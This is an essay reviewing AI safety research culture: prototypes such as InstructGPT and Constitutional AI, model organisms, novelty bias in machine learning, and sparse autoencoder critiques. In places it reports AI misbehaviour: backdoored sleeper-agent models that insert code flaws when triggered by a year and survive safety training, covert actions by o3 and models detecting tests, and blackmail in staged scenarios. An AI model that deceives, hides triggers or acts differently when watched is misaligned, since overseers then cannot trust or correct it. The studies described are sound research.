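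Between 2022 and 2025 the number of conference papers on safety rose about fifteenfold, while McAleese's estimate of technical staff only doubled. Much of the difference comes from papers with no link to a known safety organisation or funder. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026.

The growth bears on the conduct claim because it rules out the idea that criticism has kept people in general from running experiments. But most of the new authors may never have posted a proposal on LessWrong, so forum critics could have discouraged many regulars even as the field grew. The counts also can't separate the effect of a friendlier culture from that of better models, which gave people something to test.

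### Five prototypes

Companies built several well-known prototypes in these years, apart from debate and Redwood's injury classifier. All the methods below faced a version of a common objection.

In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The original model mostly continued whatever text it received. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The team then trained the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The method relied on people being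 able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

In "Constitutional AI" (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgements about harm with written principles. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the team trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and those choices replaced human rankings of harmfulness, though people still ranked answers for helpfulness. Human raters found the finished model less harmful than earlier ones trained on human feedback, and it tended to explain its refusals instead of avoiding the subject.

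People who supervise a superhuman AI will sometimes be wrong about what a good answer is. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI simulated this in a study of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which they trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a small, GPT-2-level model. The team included Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had complained earlier that year that nobody was "on the ball" on alignment. They compared the small model with a version of GPT-4 trained on correct labels, and measured how much of the gap between them GPT-4 recovered when it learned from the small model's labels. If the small model scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct labels scores 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the small model's labels scores 84%, then it has recovered 80% of the gap.

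GPT-4 recovered close to 80% on language tasks with an adjustment that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. When the team instead trained reward models for ChatGPT, the setting closest to real practice, the student usually recovered only about 10%. The team also warned that future models might find it easier to imitate their supervisors' mistakes, as the human simulator in the ELK report does. The experiment gave researchers a way to measure the objection that people can't judge superhuman work. OpenAI later dissolved the team, and Arb Research found no named successor at the end of 2025.

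In 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches models the text of the company's safety rules and trains them to reason about the rules before answering. A model first wrote out its reasoning with the rules in its prompt, and another model graded the results. The team then trained on the best examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model had to recall them. The models became better at refusing disguised harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones.

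The following year Bronson Schoen and colleagues stress-tested a version of the method meant to stop models from acting covertly against instructions. In their tests it cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also noticed more often that they were being tested, which explained part of the improvement. So the method's critics again measured a finished system, and some of them worked for OpenAI, which had built it.

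The newest of the five is a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme that uses AI agents to do the building. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). (Kirchner also led the 2022 count of alignment research and worked on weak-to-strong generalisation.) The three gave teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, one alignment failure at a time to mitigate. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks, power seeking and making claims that a source doesn't support.

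An agent reads a survey of earlier work, proposes a training method, and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor checks the code for shortcuts, such as training on test data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trains a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scores it. The agents see each other's results and continue for up to 48 hours.

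Each method is scored on three to five benchmarks by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes, and its overall score is the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. Clearly damaging the model's general abilities disqualifies a method.

On all ten failures, the leading method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

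Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in technical safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours for the task. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, for good reasons. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky, whereas the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after a test. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. The researchers were in much the same position as a forum author who writes a proposal and never gets to try it. If experienced people's first drafts fail this often,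 a failed first draft is weak evidence against the idea behind it.

The agents cost about $4 an hour in computing, compared with $150 for a researcher. At that price, the earlier screening calculation implies that nearly everything is worth testing. This applies only where a benchmark can detect the failure, and Chen and colleagues deliberately left out problems such as ELK, where a benchmark can't. The preprint has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

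### Building, measuring and breaking

A paper that shows a model lying is experimental, but it doesn't test a way to stop the lying. If most of the growth came from papers like this, the field could have moved from refuting proposals by argument to finding faults in models, which would do little to satisfy people who want more building.

A simple rule is to sort each research agenda by what it would produce if it succeeded. Building would produce a method that makes a system behave better or limits the harm it can do. Measuring would produce knowledge of what a system does or how it works. Breaking would produce evidence that a system or safeguard fails, or a system deliberately made to fail.

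Applying the rule to agendas in Arb Research's review gives the following results. The numbers in brackets are counts of papers and posts from 2025, where the review gives them.

| Group | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Building | Adjusting models during or after their initial training (18); using AI to align AI, including debate (12); removing dangerous knowledge (18); inoculation prompting (4); guidance in the prompt (5); steering a model's internal activity (4); safeguards such as filters; control, which means getting useful work safely from a model that may be hostile |
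| Measuring | Tests of capabilities (34), autonomy (13), self-awareness (11), knowledge of weapons (6) and general intelligence (5); most interpretability |
| Breaking | Red-teaming, including models that researchers train to misbehave |

The building agendas with a number total 61 items, and the five kinds of test total 69. Some agendas don't fit neatly into either group. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* defines "pragmatic interpretability" as solving a concrete problem with simple tools for looking inside models. This counts as measuring if a researcher uses the tool to find a hidden goal, but as building if they install it as a permanent alarm.

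Individual research agendas also include both building and flaw-finding. Judging by their titles, about 11 of the 18 items on removing dangerous knowledge offer a method, and about five, including *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, criticize existing methods or argue that they don't work. That ratio is probably healthy, since there were several methods to criticize.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* isn't a reliable basis for exact shares. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. It has around 800 links, up from about 200 in the 2023 edition, partly because the compilers searched more thoroughly. One commenter found that the entry on their own organisation listed papers with invented titles, apparently generated by a language model.

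The conference papers are a better basis because the language model assigned each to one of 17 subjects. Applying the same rule to them gives the following groups.

| Group | Subjects | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Alignment training, safeguards, scalable oversight, control | 829 | 36% |
| Measuring | Interpretability, dangerous capabilities, monitoring, scheming and deception | 799 | 34% |
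| Breaking | Red-teaming, model organisms | 291 | 13% |
| Attack or defence | Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Other | Multi-agent safety, theory of agents, policy and so on | 111 | 5% |

Papers on adversarial robustness may propose a defence or defeat one. If all of them were attacks, breaking would account for 25% of the total. Many measuring papers also report bad behaviour, and adding everything in that row except interpretability would bring the share to 31%, still below building at 36%. On these figures, papers that demonstrate failures do not dominate published experimental work, at least at conferences.

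Among the Anthropic work that Arb Research lists for 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*, a set of filters against jailbreaks, is a new safeguard. Most of the rest measures models or shows them failing, including *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios. But company staff also build when they train products, for example by adjusting a model's honesty before its release, and companies publish little of that work. Counting publications therefore understates how much companies build and leaves outsiders with the impression that safety researchers there mainly produce alarming demonstrations.

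### Models that fail on purpose

In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed that alignment researchers study "model organisms of misalignment", models deliberately trained to show a failure, much as biologists study disease in specially bred mice.

The best-known example appeared in January 2024. Hubinger's team at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The team then applied the usual safety training, but the bad behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training made some models better at recognising the trigger, so they looked safe in every test that lacked the trigger.

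This showed that safety training may fail to remove deception once a model has it. It didn't show that ordinary training produces deception, since the team had put it there. By the rule above, the project counts as breaking. But a few months later Monte MacDiarmid, Hubinger and other members of the team used the same models to try out a detector, a simple probe of the models' internal activity, and it picked out the dangerous cases almost perfectly. Nobody could have tested the detector without a model known to be deceptive. (The probe may have worked so well because the deception was artificial.)

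In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to it, failed. Auditors who find nothing wrong with an ordinary model can't tell whether they missed something, so planting a known flaw is one of the few ways to test whether an auditing method works.

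Work on failures has also led to ways of preventing them. Researchers noticed that a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start behaving badly in general. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this by openly asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model learns to do what it was asked and is less likely to become worse overall. When later prompts don't ask for the bad behaviour, the model mostly behaves well.

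These cases make it hard to separate critics sharply from builders. They also show why the share of papers that demonstrate failures is a poor measure of obstruction. A demonstration gives a builder a specific problem to fix and a way to check whether the fix worked, which a stock objection usually doesn't. Only five of the conference papers are mainly about model organisms, so a lot of this work must appear elsewhere.

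### Almost nobody, or a few hundred

The argument over which experiments count as alignment work intensified in June 2026. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (not the Barnett of Mechanize) had met someone who assumed that much of the safety community was working out how to align superintelligent AI. In *PSA* they replied that almost nobody was doing so directly. They listed as exceptions ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered individuals, and probably a newly announced group called Sequent. They classed most other people's work, such as evaluations, control, policy and demonstrations, as indirect. They weren't accusing anyone, and noted that they didn't work on alignment either.

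A long reply, apparently by Paul Christiano, said that "probably a few hundred" people were doing "direct alignment work". It counted research on supervising models that outperform people, on how training generalises, on interpretability and on red-teaming, because many of the lessons are likely to remain useful as AI improves. It conceded that people had invested far more in gradual improvements than in methods that would work at any level of capability. It also suggested that developing model organisms might be the best way to work on alignment, since better understanding and measurement could be most of what the field needs.

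The reply is somewhat more credible because its writer valued theoretical work. The writer thought ARC was doing some of the most promising work on the hardest problems, and that machine learning researchers and effective altruists underrate such work. The writer also saw a real chance that current methods would fail during a rapid rise in AI capabilities. But the writer had spent a lot of time with people who dismiss gradual work and found their standard arguments unpersuasive.

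The gap between the two sides' numbers comes largely from their definitions, and they disagree much less about the facts. On McAleese's list, the active organisations he files under agent foundations or theory have about 12 staff, or 2% of his total. A narrow definition that covers these people and some theorists at universities and DeepMind gives "almost nobody". If the definition also includes research on present models that is meant to carry over to later ones, a few hundred of his 600 seems reasonable.

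Nguyen and Barnett's distinction was hard to apply consistently. One commenter asked why ARC's speculative interpretability work counted when everyone else's interpretability work didn't, and suspected that they excluded anyone who worked with current models. Another asked why they had included debate, which isn't claimed to work at every level of capability and only produces a training signal. A third proposed separating methods meant to work for any AI, however capable, from methods for the first superintelligent systems, which might be much easier to align and could then help align their successors. In a later edit, Nguyen and Barnett called their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and said they didn't have strong opinions about where to draw the line.

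A disagreement about evidence lay behind the definitions. One participant thought alignment would advance as AI had, by trial and error with a rough understanding of the systems. Another replied that nobody can experiment on a hostile superintelligence and survive, so theory is the only option, however poor its record. Others cited historical examples. Einstein reached general relativity largely by reasoning, but the builders of the first nuclear reactors had to measure quantities they couldn't calculate. Neither example shows how much present models resemble future ones.

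On the conduct claim, the dispute shows that people can accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the field builds things. Someone who counts only methods for superintelligence will find few prototypes in any year. Forum critics may have little to do with this scarcity, because nobody yet has a superintelligence to test prototypes on.

### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth's 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, makes roughly the opposite complaint to the one about flaw-finding. He argues that most alignment researchers choose problems they can make progress on, like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, and that the field rewards them for it.

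He blamed selection more than individual cowardice. Researchers who get stuck on a hard problem, like Alice in his example, leave, while those like Bob have results to show a funder, so they stay and later teach the newcomers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second leave each year, about 11 and 36 remain after three years. The share working on hard problems falls from half to less than a quarter, even though nobody changed their mind and no critic attacked anyone.

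The selection Wentworth describes could explain the figures above as well as a healthy turn to experiment could. If funders were paying for visible results, the number of prototypes would rise whether or not the results helped. But Wentworth assumed that most of the work was worthless. He was offering an explanation to people who already agreed, and said he wasn't trying to convince the others. The selection may well occur, and employers do mostly want people who run experiments, but it would also occur in a field where the tractable problems were the right ones to work on.

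Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment research that Wentworth praised as an exception. He was flattered, but didn't want the conference drawn into what he called "an alignment culture war". He considered theory neglected and possibly crucial, but thought it was silly to dismiss everything else. He thought debate and similar oversight methods were vitally important, and that alarming demonstrations probably influenced policy more than long conceptual essays did. He wrote that theory might arrive too late or never produce results, and that if it did succeed, it would have to engage with ordinary experiments. He worried that parts of the rationalist community were becoming more dismissive as their influence shrank. He also quoted a fellow theorist, Adam Shai, who thought that people who reject the mainstream approach have to show that theirs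 works better.

One of the mainstream projects Oldenziel called exciting was the sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler tools on practical tasks, and gave them a lower priority. This result supports some of Wentworth's scepticism about fashionable work. But the researchers also found and published the flaw in their own programme within about a year of his essay, which he might not have predicted of people who only wanted visible success.

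Some people who replied to Oldenziel sided with Wentworth. One agreed that experimental work was valuable but thought an additional researcher would do more good working on theory, because so few people did. Another complained of having explained the main obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers, who then carried on as if they hadn't heard. Someone replied "I don't believe you" when Oldenziel said that people in these fields understood the problem very well.

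When pressed for specifics, this critic compared interpretability to learning arithmetic by studying the transistors in a calculator. A researcher replied that a capable AI might exploit whatever people had failed to understand at the lower level. The critic answered that such an AI would find something to exploit anyway, so people needed to learn to make one that didn't want to.

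## Criticism in AI safety and the preference for novelty in machine learning

Much of the recent growth in alignment experiments consists of papers at machine learning conferences. These conferences and their reviewers tend to prefer new methods to checks, replications and negative results, a tendency known as novelty bias. Defenders of a critical safety culture can also argue that if machine learning gives too much credit for new methods, a smaller field that gives extra credit to critics might correct this. But it can do so only if safety researchers criticise the work that machine learning overrates.

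### What reviewers reward

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) wrote in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that peer review in machine learning "places a premium on technical novelty". They suspected that authors respond by adding complicated parts to their models and fancy mathematics to their papers. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that his paper needed more equations. The colleague didn't approve of this, but knew that equations helped persuade reviewers.

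When authors make several changes at once, readers can't tell which ones helped without an ablation study, which removes the changes one at a time. Lipton and Steinhardt's best example is a series of published improvements that authors had credited to new network designs. Another team found that the gains came from better tuning of the training settings. With equal tuning, the best results came from the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997.

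In a short workshop paper, *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) worried that rigour had not kept up with the pace of the field. The winner's curse is a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Something similar happens when researchers compare many methods and publish the best. Suppose ten methods each have a true accuracy of 80%, and someone tests each on a separate set of 1,000 examples. The highest of the ten scores will be about 82% on average, with the extra two points due to luck.

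Lipton and Steinhardt said that they weren't offering a balanced view and could only speculate about causes. They also gave reasons to tolerate some sloppiness. The breakthrough 2012 paper on image recognition had no ablations, and several of its techniques later proved unnecessary, but the results were so good and the experiments so expensive that delaying the paper to run ablations might not have been worthwhile. They added that high standards can keep out unusual ideas. People who complain about AI safety culture say much the same about alignment proposals. Steinhardt had co-written a well-known list of AI safety problems in 2016, so at least one early critic of machine learning's habits came from safety research.

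### A proposed track for refutations

Seven years later, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed that the main conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They listed prominent papers that other researchers had contested. One won an award at ICML in 2022 for a method meant to protect the privacy of training data. Critics argued that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the conclusion.

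In another case, the experiments were sound but the conclusion was too broad. Several teams had warned that AI models would degrade rapidly as they learned from the output of earlier models, but their experiments trained each new model only on the previous one's output. When other researchers mixed that output with real data, they found little or no degradation.

One of the examples comes from alignment research. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far this moves the system from its ordinary behaviour, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. In 2020 a team at OpenAI gave its value as

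log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For 16 answers this is about 1.84. But the formula gives only an upper limit. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives each half the time. The better one will almost certainly appear among 16 attempts, and the true divergence is then about 0.69. The error shrinks when there are many possible answers and each is very unlikely, as with long texts, so it may have had little effect. Still, researchers relied on the formula in several studies, including the test of Goodhart's law by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the correct values would change the results.

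Some researchers think that critical papers have a harder time in review, because many reviewers don't care about the paper being criticized and a few have ties to its authors. One researcher found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned rival. He said so only on Twitter, because he thought the field wouldn't value a publication. Critics who do publish may find few readers. One reply to a famous paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the original.

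The new track would accept only critiques that address an important claim, rest on strong evidence and help guide later work. Reviewers would reject nitpicking, and the original authors could respond. These rules wouldn't prevent every mistake. One team reported breaking a defence against adversarial images, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they relied partly on anecdotes because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about critiques of published papers. There are also counterexamples, such as a 2021 paper that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning and a 2018 study that defeated most of nine defences for image classifiers, both of which won awards. NeurIPS measured the inconsistency of its reviewing in 2014 and 2021, but inconsistency doesn't show a preference for novelty. A direct test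 would send reviewers two versions of the same paper that differ in whether the new method beats the old one. Nobody seems to have published such a test for machine learning in 2025 or 2026.

NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a small community experiment, would become an official track at the December 2026 conference. The organisers wrote that the usual standard of novelty doesn't easily reward people who check published results, and that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Schaeffer and colleagues want a broader track that would also take papers disputing the interpretation of reproducible results.

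### The sparse autoencoder reports

The best recent example of safety researchers correcting a popular method is their work on sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized in 2025. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce a network's activity accurately while using only a few of the autoencoder's many thousands of features at a time. Ideally, each feature matches one concept, such as living rooms.

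Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the model's internal activity. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of only two earlier studies in which autoencoders had failed to help with a practical task. That is surprisingly few for a field with a reputation for finding flaws, given how much researchers had worked on the method since 2023.

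At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested autoencoders on a task companies need done, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected an autoencoder to do well on unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data. They compared it with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activity.

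The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful requests contained jailbreaks, which differed between the training and test sets. The team also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt.

- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests.
- A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples.
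- A detector with about 20 features fitted them, and also did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests.
- Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reproduction of the activity than on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information. But autoencoders did help the team clean its data by revealing differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples, which a probe could have used to tell them apart without detecting harmfulness. Smith and colleagues pointed out that removing these differences made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the probe benefited from the cleaning too.

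The team had released a large set of autoencoders for others to use, so it was criticising a programme it had invested heavily in. It suggested that the field had over-invested in autoencoders, but still expected them to help people investigate puzzling behaviour in models.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test, asking whether adding autoencoders to several ordinary methods would improve performance on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples, then measured its performance on another, so that a method that was merely lucky on the first set got no credit for it. Under normal conditions, they chose an autoencoder for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoders brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the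 other. In direct comparisons, autoencoders also failed to beat ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples differed from the training ones.

The two studies are not independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and their main results come from versions of the same language model, although Kantamneni's team repeated its core experiments on another. But the researchers had no obvious wish to get these results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had "really wanted" autoencoders to win. They had mistakenly believed promising results several times, and the autoencoders' advantage disappeared each time they found a stronger method for comparison.

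Other researchers followed up on the criticism. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for ICML 2026, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of these features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder could therefore score respectably on the measure researchers had used for years while missing nearly all the features it was supposed to find. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues defended a narrower use. They argued that autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts, as in the detection tasks, but are especially good at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

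This is what advocates of productive criticism hope for. Critics reported a measurable failure, others investigated the cause, and defenders made a more modest, testable claim. However, safety researchers had done much to make autoencoders popular. The episode shows that they can correct their own fashions, which is not enough to support the defence.

### Whether critics and authors reach each other

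Safety researchers can correct errors in machine learning research only if they read its papers closely and criticise them with experiments or proofs, and if the authors read the criticism. The autoencoder studies easily met these conditions because many of the critics had built what they were criticising.

Rohin Shah doubted that most commenters on the alignment forums knew enough machine learning to judge the details of a paper. Their practice at criticising alignment proposals may not help much either, because someone who is good at imagining how a superintelligence would get round a rule may never think to ask whether the rival method in a paper was tuned properly. None of the corrections that Schaeffer and colleagues describe is credited to the forums.

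A dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning shows how the two sides can misunderstand each other. In this formal model, a robot tries to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. One of its inventors later complained that people from LessWrong had attacked it as a failed solution to alignment. He said he had meant it as a language for describing a class of alignment problems, and that its assumptions could be useful without being realistic. The head of LessWrong replied that the site had more than 100 posts about the model, and that a better-known co-author had promoted it as a solution. He also pointed out that the inventor had not explained himself on the site. The inventor had explained the idea to many of the site's members in person, but saw no point in posting where he expected hostility.

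The critics had read the paper, at least one of them more than five times, but they were responding to claims made elsewhere. The inventor had largely stopped reading their posts, so writing more of them couldn't correct the inventor's views. Experiments wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the model was for.

Critics can also fail because a paper makes no claim definite enough to test. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method meant to keep training data private. Its inventors never defined what they meant by private, so nobody could prove them wrong. Vague alignment proposals are hard to criticize for the same reason, and a critical culture does some good when it makes authors say what would count as failure.

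### Forum posts, peer review and a new journal

Better reviewing might bring critics and authors together, but alignment researchers have long disagreed about where it should happen. Those who avoid conferences and journals complain that decisions are slow, with four months considered fast, and that few reviewers know enough about alignment to comment on what matters. Many have also never learned to write papers that conferences accept. Some see no problem with avoiding these venues, because they already get comments from colleagues. Others reply that colleagues tend to share an author's assumptions, and that people seek too little criticism from outsiders because it is unpleasant and hard to use.

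Only invited members can post directly on the Alignment Forum. Everyone else has to post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes the work. One academic found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum.

The autoencoder studies show what each format is good for. Smith and colleagues published theirs as a collection of informal findings that they didn't think would make a good paper, so a venue that accepted only polished papers might never have received it. Kantamneni and Engels first wrote a forum post and then a paper, which ICML accepted in 2025. In between, as they reported in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, their results became "substantially more negative". Readers who saw only the first post would have had too favourable a view of autoencoders. But the results changed because Kantamneni and Engels looked for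 stronger comparisons, which a forum author can also do.

*An Alignment Journal* (2026), by managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, presents the plan for a new journal that aims to combine the speed of a forum with the care of a good review. The editors want work that deserves closer examination than a blog post gets but has little chance at a conference, for instance because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. At first they will publish mainly theory, along with experiments that inform it.

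The journal plans to pay and credit its reviewers. It will publish each accepted paper with a "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer explains who should read the paper, what it contributes and what its limitations are. Language models will look for checkable errors and check reviewers' comments against the paper. The advisers include Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented the AI safety method called debate, and Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI model became a standard example of a design with a hidden flaw.

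This design could change which kind of criticism earns respect. Reviewers would get money and public credit for describing a paper's strengths and limits, and readers would find the description beside the paper, where Schaeffer and colleagues want refutations to be. Riedel and MacKinlay admit that the journal could instead become a bottleneck that people use to chase status. They promise to publish figures on its speed and on authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community finds it useful. But because the journal begins with alignment theory, it won't correct many overrated machine learning methods. It is more likely to help alignment authors whose work now gets a quick verdict on a forum or no review at all.

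### Different work, different errors

Safety researchers probably publish too few papers to offset novelty bias. Even if every safety paper that the leading conferences accepted in 2026 before NeurIPS had refuted a different paper from the rest of the field, only about one in eleven of those papers would have been refuted.

Harsh criticism of AI safety proposals wouldn't cancel machine learning's bias toward novelty, even if the field of critics were much larger, because the two affect different work. Suppose the forums receive 100 proposals and the conferences 100 new methods, and half of each deserve support. The forums support only 30 proposals, all of them good, while the conferences accept 70 methods, including all the good ones. Together they approve 100 out of 200, which is the right number, but they have rejected 20 good proposals and accepted 20 bad methods.

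The available evidence seems to fit this example better than the defence. Novelty bias affects which experiments get into conferences, while stock objections mostly affect written proposals on forums. The defence is strongest where safety researchers test published methods, as they have with autoencoders. Those cases support paying people to run careful comparisons, but they don't justify quickly dismissing a newcomer's idea.

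Some authors may suffer from both biases. Someone who builds a simple alignment method that works about as well as an existing one may hear from forum readers that it won't work on a superintelligence, and from conference reviewers that it isn't new. ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers could find out how common this is. They could look for alignment methods that were both posted on a forum and submitted to the conference, then compare the objections each method received in the two places.
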